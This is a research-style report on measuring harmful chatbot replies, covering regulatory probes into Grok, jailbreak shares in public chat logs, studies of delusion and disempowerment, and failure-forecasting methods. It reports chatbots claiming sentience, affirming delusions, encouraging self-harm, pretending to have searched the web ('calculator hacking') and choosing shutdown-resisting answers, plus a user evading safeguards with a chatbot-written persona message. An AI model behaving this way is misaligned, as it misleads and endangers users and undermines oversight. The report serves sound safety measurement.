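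Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornography. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, Ofcom decided in February that xAI, which builds Grok, was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. X, which runs the site, remains under investigation.

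In the same month Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers would use their own accounts and devices to study X and Grok during February and March. Such an audit can produce a test rate. Ofcom can also legally require X to provide information, and says it has gathered an extensive amount this way. It could therefore ask for data that outside researchers lacked, such as the number of requests Grok refused and the prompts behind deleted images.

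Ofcom had published no such figures by 14 October 2026, when it updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then it had narrowed the case to illegal content and related duties, and had made no finding on whether X broke the law. It had found that accounts without verified ages could sometimes reach pornography on X. X then fixed the problem, which Ofcom said was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

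The European Commission opened its own case in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. The Commission said the risks from Grok "seem to have materialised", according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). It is examining whether X assessed those risks before adding Grok's features to the site.

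Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included it because it was part of X's service or a related system. If the reports are as incomplete as she says, X had not formally examined the default behaviour that it later had to change. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites *Washington Post* reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The Commission had not decided the case when she published her article on 3 December 2026, the week a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

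## What logs of real conversations show about who prompts harmful replies

The researchers who counted Grok's images did not classify the prompts that produced them. Several collections of text conversations include both users' prompts and the chatbot's replies, so a researcher could check whether each harmful reply followed a jailbreak, an openly harmful request, an ordinary request or a long conversation that gradually became harmful.

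No published study appears to have measured who prompts harmful replies in a representative sample of chatbot users. In the public logs, people who wanted sexual or hateful text seem to have mostly asked for it without any recognisable jailbreak. Studies of delusion and dependence describe a very different group, who mostly wanted reassurance. These studies cover different users and chatbots and define harm differently, so nobody can combine their results into one overall breakdown.

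### The public collections of 2023 and 2024

One of the earliest collections, *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), came from the online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. It contains 10,166 messages, randomly sampled from the first messages users sent the chatbot between 30 March and 12 April 2023. An automated filter set aside many messages that were very unlikely to be toxic, and four researchers labelled the rest. They judged 7.10 percent of the full sample toxic, and separately labelled 1.75 percent as jailbreaks, meaning attempts to trick the chatbot. If all the jailbreaks also counted as toxic, as the researchers' description implies, they made up about a quarter of the toxic messages.

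That quarter is a share of prompts. Lin and colleagues did not label the replies, so their data do not show how many of the jailbreaks worked. *CourtGuard* (2026), which audits the labels, describes entries with no reply and jailbreaks that the chatbot refused.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, dating from April to August 2023. About 210,000 users, counted by IP address, held these conversations on the Vicuna demo or Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models side by side. Both were free and required no registration. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, or about 5 percent, and 62 percent of those contained sexual content. The true rate is probably higher, because when Lin and colleagues tested the tool on their own data, it caught only 11.7 percent of the messages that people had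 judged toxic.

Zheng and colleagues did not label jailbreaks separately. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) later searched the English part of the collection, nearly 1.5 million user messages, for stock phrases that try to override a chatbot's rules. They found such phrases in 0.43 percent of messages, and a language model confirmed 82 percent of the matches in a sample. OpenAI's tool had flagged 3.65 percent of messages, mostly because users were asking for toxic content. Adding messages that matched the researchers' wider list of hostile phrases raised the flagged share to 4.96 percent. Jailbreak wording therefore appeared in fewer than one in ten of all flagged messages.

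This is much lower than the quarter in ToxicChat, although many of the conversations came from the same demo. Lin and colleagues read the messages, so they could recognise original tricks that a list of familiar phrases would miss. They also looked only at first messages, where Zeng and colleagues found that jailbreaks were concentrated. Because jailbreaks tend to come first, counting messages understates their effect. A user may open with a jailbreak and follow it with ten plain requests that contain no suspicious phrase but succeed only because of the first message.

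*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes just over a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from about 205,000 IP addresses. Users got free, anonymous access if they agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations. At least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46 percent of user messages and 6.58 percent of replies. The classifiers often disagreed, and both flagged only 3.73 percent of user messages. Of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.5 percent were sexual.

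Zhao and colleagues also searched for seven jailbreak prompts that were circulating online and recorded how often a classifier flagged the reply. Users sent these prompts 9,845 times, and multiplying each prompt's count by its success rate gives about 5,100 flagged replies. The seven prompts therefore directly produced about 3 percent of WildChat's roughly 174,000 flagged replies (6.58 percent of 2.64 million). This is a minimum for the share that followed any jailbreak.

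The true share must be higher, because the calculation leaves out all other jailbreaks and any later replies in the same conversations. If each successful jailbreak led to four more flagged replies, the seven prompts would account for about 15 percent. Reaching half would take about 16 more replies per success, which seems unlikely because only 3.7 percent of WildChat conversations went beyond ten exchanges. Jailbreaks as a whole could still account for half if other kinds were several times as common as these seven.

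A few users did much of the jailbreaking. The most common of the seven jailbreak prompts came from 211 users, who sent it an average of about 18 times each. At most 0.6 percent of WildChat's users tried any of the seven, and the share is lower if some users tried more than one.

Zhao and colleagues also ran OpenAI's tool on 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and it flagged 3.08 percent of user messages and 4.12 percent of replies. Even if every flagged message had received a flagged reply, a quarter of the flagged replies would have followed a message the tool had not flagged. Some of those messages may have been ordinary requests. Others may have been harmful requests that the tool missed, or prompts such as "go on" in the middle of an already explicit story.

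| Collection | Flagged user messages | Flagged replies | Jailbreaks | Link from flagged replies to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 7.10% of first messages | Not labelled | 1.75% of first messages | None |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.65% (English) | 4.12% (small sample) | 0.43% of user messages (English, known phrases) | Only counts of conversations |
| WildChat | 10.46% | 6.58% | 9,845 uses of seven known prompts | Only for those seven prompts |

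### Studies that count every harmful request as a jailbreak

Zheng and colleagues called a conversation a jailbreak "attempt" if OpenAI's tool flagged any of the user's messages and a "success" if it flagged any reply. By that definition, a plain request for an explicit story counts as an attempt, even if nobody trained the model to refuse it. Their counts don't distinguish jailbreaks from openly harmful requests, but they are useful for comparing models. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

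| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% |

Users of Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat made flagged requests about equally often, but the share of conversations with a flagged reply was more than 15 times as large for Vicuna-13B. Llama 2's developers had trained it to refuse such requests, while Vicuna had no comparable safety training. Some users chose which model to talk to, so the requests were not identical, but the models' default behaviour probably explains most of a difference that large.

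Zheng and colleagues also sent 50 selected jailbreak conversations to several models. A later version of Vicuna-13B gave flagged replies to 66 percent of them and Llama-2-13B-chat to 16 percent, a ratio of about four. The ratio was much larger in ordinary traffic. One likely reason is that safety training stops plain requests better than it stops jailbreaks.

In WildChat, the classifiers flagged a larger share of replies than of user messages in April and May 2023. The share of flagged replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in late June. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) found that the toxicity of users' messages in WildChat stayed roughly stable over the whole period, so the drop apparently came from the update rather than from a change in what users asked for.

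Creo and colleagues pooled 2.2 million conversations, mostly from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the chatbot scored as toxic on an automated measure (36,288 conversations), and as an unsuccessful one if only the user did (73,941). The chatbot therefore gave a toxic reply in about a third of the conversations with a toxic user.

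They classified everything else as normal, including any toxic reply to a user who had written nothing toxic. Critics of the jailbreak explanation would most want to count those replies, but the published totals do not show how many there were. The definition may also help explain the study's main finding, that jailbreaks are no more complex than ordinary conversations. If most of the "jailbreaks" were plain requests for toxic text, they had no reason to be complex.

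### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

The classifiers used on the public collections are good at finding text that is offensive in itself, but they would miss a polite reply agreeing with a frightened user that he is being followed. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such replies in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work.

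The study examines what the researchers call disempowerment, in which a conversation can give someone false beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. The researchers could seldom observe these results, so they mainly rated a conversation's potential to produce them, on a scale from none to severe. Claude would get a mild rating for false beliefs if it left a wrong statistic uncorrected, and a severe one if it confirmed a delusion about a government plot. The researchers set this standard themselves, and many of the conversations they rated may have done no harm.

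The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest. No person read the users' conversations without permission. In a test, over 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated as severe would still count as agreement.

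The researchers found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer but still occurred in more than one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. In addition, 0.048 percent of conversations showed signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and 0.018 percent showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. The researchers think these last two figures are probably minimums, because people seldom return to a chatbot to say they regret its advice.

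As with Meta's romantic conversations, the rate for some subjects was much higher than the overall rate. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of disempowerment. For software development, which made up about 40 percent of use, the figure was under 1 percent.

Users played an active part in these exchanges. When Claude reinforced false beliefs, it most often agreed with what the user already thought and rarely invented the false information. Users commonly asked for confirmation and built on it when Claude gave it, and most of these conversations escalated. People who wanted moral verdicts asked questions such as "am I wrong" and rarely disputed the answer. These findings are less exact than the rates because a model derived them from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

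Asking a chatbot whether you are wrong is an ordinary request, and someone who asks it 40 times about an ex-partner is still not trying to get past a safeguard. A good reply might help them think it through. Drift over the course of the conversation may have caused the escalation in the conversations that escalated, but the study did not test whether Claude would have replied better if the same question had come first.

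In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgment against their own values, probably because many said they regretted it. Training a chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore make disempowering replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score replies during training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such replies.

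The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, or whether its users had become more vulnerable or more willing to confide in it.

The study cannot measure what share of harmful replies came from jailbreaks, because the screening step also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. It does show that a recent, heavily trained chatbot sometimes gave worrying replies to the remaining users, nearly all of whom had no harmful purpose.

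### Logs from people with delusions

Two studies from the spring of 2026 used conversations donated by people who said chatbots had harmed them, or by their families. Many of the 19 participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* came from a support group, and journalists referred others. They contributed 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message for 28 behaviours. Its labels matched the human majority label about as well as the raters' labels matched each other (kappas of 0.57 and 0.61).

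The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. Romantic messages and claims of sentience were more common in longer conversations. This could be because a chatbot's behavior drifts as a conversation goes on, but people who enjoy a romance with a chatbot may also keep talking longer.

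The chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about a tenth of the 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts. The study gives two figures, 33 percent and 17 percent, for how often it encouraged violence after the 82 messages expressing violent thoughts. The 17 percent figure looks like a mistake, because the study elsewhere gives 16.7 percent as the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

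At least one participant worked around the safeguards. This user asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality despite them, then pasted that message into new conversations. This is a jailbreak by the definition used for the other cases. But the chatbot wrote the message, much as ChatGPT allegedly suggested a pretext to Adam Raine, and the user seems to have wanted to keep a companion rather than obtain anything prohibited.

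In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from the same project to study who was driving the delusions. A language model classified 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. Adjusting for the model's error rates, measured against human raters, would lower these figures to roughly 13 and 26 percent, so the chatbots would still have endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users.

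The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The effect can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, or from either party to its own later messages. After k more turns, the remaining effect is:

remaining effect = initial effect × e^(−λk)

A user's delusional message had a strong initial effect on the chatbot, about four and a half times as strong as the chatbot's on the user. But that effect faded quickly (its decay rate, λ, was 1.51), with only about 22 percent left after one more turn and almost none after five. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages faded more slowly (λ = 0.27), with about 76 percent left after one turn and 26 percent after five. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's effect on itself was the strongest of the four influences.

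These results suggest that users often set off a burst of delusional talk and that the chatbot then kept it going. A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the data much worse. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence concerns the order of events and does not prove causation. Something outside the conversation, such as a week without sleep, could make a user's messages more delusional regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

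### Which way each source is skewed

Free, anonymous services attract people who want content that other services refuse. Zeng and colleagues found signs of this in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The share of first messages, sent before any model had replied, that OpenAI's tool flagged for harassment or hate varied about 36-fold between models, or 15-fold after they removed duplicates. Models with weaker safeguards generally drew more of these messages. People seeking refused content probably raise the share of harmful replies that follow jailbreaks, but they also send many openly harmful requests. People in distress may avoid a service that publishes their conversations, which would mean fewer harmful replies to ordinary requests.

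Weak safeguards lower the share of harmful replies that come from jailbreaks, because people don't need a trick to get an answer from a model that doesn't refuse. Suppose 1,000 people make openly harmful requests and 100 try a jailbreak. A weak model might comply with 80 percent of the open requests and 90 percent of the jailbreaks. That would produce 800 harmful replies to open requests and 90 to jailbreaks, so jailbreaks would account for about 10 percent of the total. If a stronger model complied with 2 percent of the open requests and 30 percent of the jailbreaks, it would give 20 and 30 harmful replies, and jailbreaks would account for 60 percent.

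These numbers are invented, but the difference between Vicuna and Llama 2 suggests that safeguards work roughly this way. The jailbreak share may therefore be higher for today's chatbots than in the 2023 logs, at least for content that companies train them to refuse. A high jailbreak share can even be a good sign, since in this example the stronger model gave 50 harmful replies instead of 890.

Detection methods also affect the estimated share of harmful replies that come from jailbreaks. Searching for known jailbreak phrases misses new ones, which makes the share look too low. Toxicity classifiers make it look too high, because they detect the kinds of text that people deliberately request but miss harms such as reinforced delusions. Counting those harms would raise the total without adding many jailbreaks.

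Jailbreaks are underrepresented in logs donated by members of support groups for people harmed by chatbots, because people who jailbreak chatbots for fun are unlikely to join such groups.

Anthropic's removal of malicious users also lowers the jailbreak share, in this case by design. Another company could raise the share through its choice of exclusions, for instance by counting only replies that contain prohibited words. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so a rival could apply them to its own chatbot, but an outsider cannot take another sample of Claude conversations to check the results.

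WildChat's full conversations are public, so researchers could sample its flagged replies and read what led up to each one. They could then estimate what share followed jailbreaks, but the result would apply only to the kind of people who used an anonymous service in 2023 and 2024.

### Why intent is hard to label

Even a researcher with perfect access would often be unsure which route a conversation had taken. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs the same questions with different motives. Someone who asks what to do about a wild animal in a suburb probably wants to stay safe, but could be planning to provoke or capture it for fun. The wording is the same either way, so the paper's annotator instructions include an "ambiguous" category.

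OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses a similar scale, with an automated grader rating a user's intent as definitely benign, definitely malicious or unclear. The unclear rating is appropriate when intent is ambiguous, but it leaves some replies unassigned. If, of 1,000 harmful replies, 200 clearly followed a jailbreak, 300 clearly did not, and the grader could not classify the other 500, the jailbreak share could be anything from 20 to 70 percent.

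Small changes in wording can also move a prompt from one category to another. For *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), researchers had a language model write versions of the same task with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. The model often made the ambiguous version sound too innocent or too malicious, and the researchers discarded sets that still failed after revision.

Reading the whole conversation helps with some of these cases. *TRACE* (2026) uses a scale that separates conversations heading towards something harmful from those in which the user has disguised a harmful request so that any useful answer would have to contain the harmful material. This helps to tell drift from a jailbreak, but a novelist whose plot becomes darker and a user patiently building up to a prohibited question can produce very similar conversations for a long time.

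Creo and colleagues defined jailbreaks by their outcome because they considered intent too hard to measure reliably. This makes the labels easier to apply, but it builds in an assumption about who caused the reply.

### How the answer depends on the harm

The logs contain almost nothing about weapons information. Zheng and colleagues reported categories for sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm, and a calm question about chemistry might fall into none of them. Companies defend heavily against requests for weapons information, so plain requests should mostly fail and jailbreaks should account for a relatively large share of the successes. However, AISI found that systems answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A question that looks like ordinary science can also lead to a harmful answer.

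The public logs are most informative about sexual content, most of which seems to have followed openly harmful requests. Jailbreaks played some part. Judging by their names, at least three of the seven jailbreak prompts in WildChat were for erotica, and those three account for about four fifths of the flagged replies from the seven. An explicit story written for an adult who asked for it breaks many companies' rules, but few critics would consider it as serious as a sexual reply to a child.

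Conversations about self-harm are too rare in these collections to break down harmful replies by what the user had asked. OpenAI's tool flagged only 863 of the million LMSYS conversations for self-harm, and people used that site mainly to compare models. The estimates OpenAI published in 2025 cover a much larger and more typical group of users, but they don't include this breakdown.

Jailbreaks are a weak explanation for replies that affirm delusions. The users in the Claude study and the donated logs were mostly telling a chatbot what they believed and asking whether it agreed. No company prohibits that question, so there was usually no refusal to get around. Users did contribute, often by pressing for agreement, but an operator can expect people to want agreement and can train its chatbot not to agree with false beliefs.

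## Estimating and forecasting rare failures from samples

Nobody can read every reply a popular chatbot gives, and a model awaiting release has not replied to any users yet. Companies therefore have to work from samples. A sample's failure rate can exactly match the overall rate without showing how the failures are spread across prompts.

### Two chatbots with the same failure rate

Suppose two chatbots each give harmful replies 0.01 percent of the time. The first has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful reply to any prompt. The second always gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 10,000 and never to the others. Each gives about 100 harmful replies per million, so a company that published only the average would report the same figure for both.

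A person who repeatedly sends the patchy chatbot's dangerous prompt to both chatbots would get very different results. With the uniform chatbot, the chance of at least one harmful reply in k tries is 1 − 0.9999^k.

| Times the person sends the prompt | Chance of a harmful reply, uniform chatbot | Chance of a harmful reply, patchy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 100% |
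| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |

If suicidal teenagers tend to type the dangerous prompt, the patchy chatbot is far worse for them. It is also easier to repair, since the operator only has to find one prompt and fix the chatbot's response to it.

Real models seem to fall in between. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 overtly harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but with 74 percent at least once when it generated 10,000 random replies to each. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

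An automated judge scored these replies, and its mistakes could explain part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then after 10,000 replies to each request it would have flagged at least one reply for 63 percent of requests, even if the model refused every time. But the judge flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for Olmo, so unless it made more mistakes on Llama's replies, false alarms cannot explain most of Llama's 74 percent.

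A user who resends a plain request until the chatbot complies has not used a jailbreak, and a company that tests each request once would miss most such failures. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a company can't learn much about other wordings by testing one.

### Reading more of the risky replies

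In stratified sampling, reviewers divide replies into groups and read a larger share of the risky group, so they find more violations for the same effort. For example, they might read 1,000 of the 10,000 replies that a filter flags and 5,000 of the 990,000 that it doesn't.

| | Replies | Read | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 800 |
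| Unflagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 1 (0.02%) | 198 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 81 | 998 |

The reviewers estimate each group's total by multiplying its size by its violation rate, then add the totals and divide by the number of replies in all groups. This gives an overall violation rate of about 0.1 percent. Dividing the 81 violations by the 6,000 replies read would give 1.35 percent, which is far too high because the reviewers deliberately read so many flagged replies.

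A single unflagged reply accounts for a fifth of the estimate. If the reviewer had judged that reply harmless, the estimate would have dropped to 0.08 percent, and a second violation would have raised it to 0.12 percent. Even if the reviewer had found no violations among the 5,000, by the 3/n rule there could still be up to about 594 among all the unflagged replies.

The method is still much more precise than reading 6,000 replies chosen at random. A random sample would contain about six violations, giving a margin of error of about 80 percent of the estimate, compared with about 42 percent here. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged replies, so even reading all 10,000 flagged replies would only reduce the margin to about 39 percent. A company that reviewed only flagged replies, as Snap may have done, would report 0.08 percent and would not learn what its filter had missed.

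*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same principle to tasks that models almost always get right. Its method learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples those inputs more often, and gives each failure less weight to compensate. For failure rates of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent, the standard error was about 1 percent of the rate. Among models that all exceeded 99.9 percent accuracy, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

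Angell and colleagues applied a similar correction to replies. They altered each model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected its replies, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. This method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on ChatGPT.

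### Forecasting the worst prompt

Researchers can also use a small test to predict failures that did not appear in it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be among many more prompts than they had tested.

They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the share of replies that would show the behaviour if someone sent the prompt again and again. Every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 for the uniform chatbot, while for the patchy chatbot one prompt in 10,000 has a probability of 1 and the rest have 0. Measuring this probability is more informative than recording a pass or a fail, because it can show that one prompt is riskier than another even if neither has produced a failure yet.

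The forecast uses only the riskiest prompts in the test. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Write ψ(n) for the score that only one prompt in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the riskiest prompts this score lies roughly on a straight line when plotted against log n:

log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

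The researchers estimate a (which is negative) and b from the ten highest scores in the test. They can then solve for the score at a much larger n and convert it back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

Suppose that in a small test, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 percent, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 percent. These invented figures determine the line that the table extends.

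| Number of prompts | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

In this example, the worst of 1,000 prompts almost always gets a safe reply, but the worst of a million gets a harmful reply about once in 18 tries.

For the main test, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. The researchers mostly measured the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate this without generating thousands of replies. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

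Across all settings, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share was 86 percent when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. If the 72 percent and the 1.7 come from the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average.

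Underestimates matter most for safety because they could lead a company to release a dangerous model. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic because it counted any reply that contained a key piece of dangerous information. In some cases, no prompt in the small sample produced such a reply more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The forecasts predicted this in 75 percent of those cases.

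In another experiment, which involved no attackers, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer, such as resisting a shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. This suggests the approach can work for ordinary use, although a model may act differently in conversation than on a multiple-choice test.

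Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when a model replies once to each of many prompts. This chance can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts had a 0.01 percent chance of eliciting a harmful reply, at least one such reply would be almost certain.

This method fails for the patchy chatbot. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of missing the dangerous one. Every other prompt has an elicitation probability of zero, so a test that missed the dangerous prompt would give no trend to extend. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents. If the test leaves out a rare group of high-risk tasks, the forecast can be too low, because the worst failure in deployment comes from that group.

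Even without such a gap, a forecast based on ten prompts depends heavily on which prompts were in the test. The researchers never checked a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular chatbots handle billions of messages. They also used prompts generated by a model rather than written by users. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models give extremely long or repetitive replies. Their results varied substantially with the method of generating prompts, and they warn against reading such probabilities as rates in real use.

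### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's researchers have tried to solve the problem of unrealistic prompts by using real conversations, and the company's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol rely on this approach. They published early work in December 2025 and a full evaluation in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues draw a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and automated graders check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast. The researchers later use the same graders to measure the new model's rate in real traffic and compare it with the forecast.

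A random sample contains ordinary requests, jailbreaks and long conversations in roughly their real proportions, so a forecast based on it estimates the failure rate in actual traffic rather than in tests. Models are also less likely to classify replayed conversations as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of real or replayed ones.

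The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the observed rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of reply | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
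| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something.)

The forecasts were best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts correctly predicted only seven.

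The forecasts of the rates were less impressive. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall, although replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts were too low in 8 of the 11 categories of disallowed content. The worst miss was on calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

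Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product. They estimate that the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

Sample size also limits the method. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. The researchers suggest stratified sampling for such cases.

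The observed rates are more detailed than anything Snap or Meta published. GPT-5.4's rates for the 11 categories of disallowed content add up to about 0.31 percent of replies. If the categories overlapped completely, the total would be 0.11 percent, still 11 times Snap's 0.01 percent. But OpenAI counted more kinds of content in a different product, and it left out several groups of conversations, including those of users who had opted out of model improvement and those with attached files.

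The paper does not break down these failures by type of prompt. OpenAI could do so from the same data, because each graded reply comes with the conversation that led to it. A breakdown would show how many of the bad replies followed jailbreaks, a figure no company has yet published.

### What can make a forecast out of date

Both kinds of forecast assume that future prompts will resemble past ones. A change in users' habits can raise a traffic rate by itself, as with Meta's romantic conversations. If sharing online made the patchy chatbot's dangerous prompt ten times as common, that chatbot's failure rate would rise tenfold, while the uniform chatbot's would stay the same. Attackers look for prompts that work and then reuse them, and Jones and colleagues did not test the effect of this reuse.

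New features can attract requests that were rare or absent in old conversations. In late December 2025, X began letting users edit posted pictures with Grok. Replaying November's conversations would not have predicted the millions of sexualized images that followed, because replay shows only how a model would answer past requests and can't estimate how many new ones a feature will attract. Testers would have had to imagine how people might use the feature, and this misuse was easy to foresee.

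A change to the system prompt can make a forecast useless within hours. An estimate made on 6 July 2025 of Grok's rate of hateful replies would not have applied two days later, because xAI had added new instructions. Replay is well suited to testing such changes. xAI could have replayed a sample of recent threads with the new instructions before adding them, much as it experimented with removing them afterwards.

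Failure rates also vary while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the typical week-to-week variation within a release was larger than the typical change between releases. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. A published rate should therefore come with the dates it covers as well as the model's name.

### Who can check a published rate

Outside researchers cannot repeat OpenAI's measurements because they do not have its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (June 2026), Sheahan and Carroll tested whether the public WildChat collection could substitute for those conversations. They replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT's real traffic. For 95 percent of the estimates, the two rates were within a factor of about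 11 of each other.

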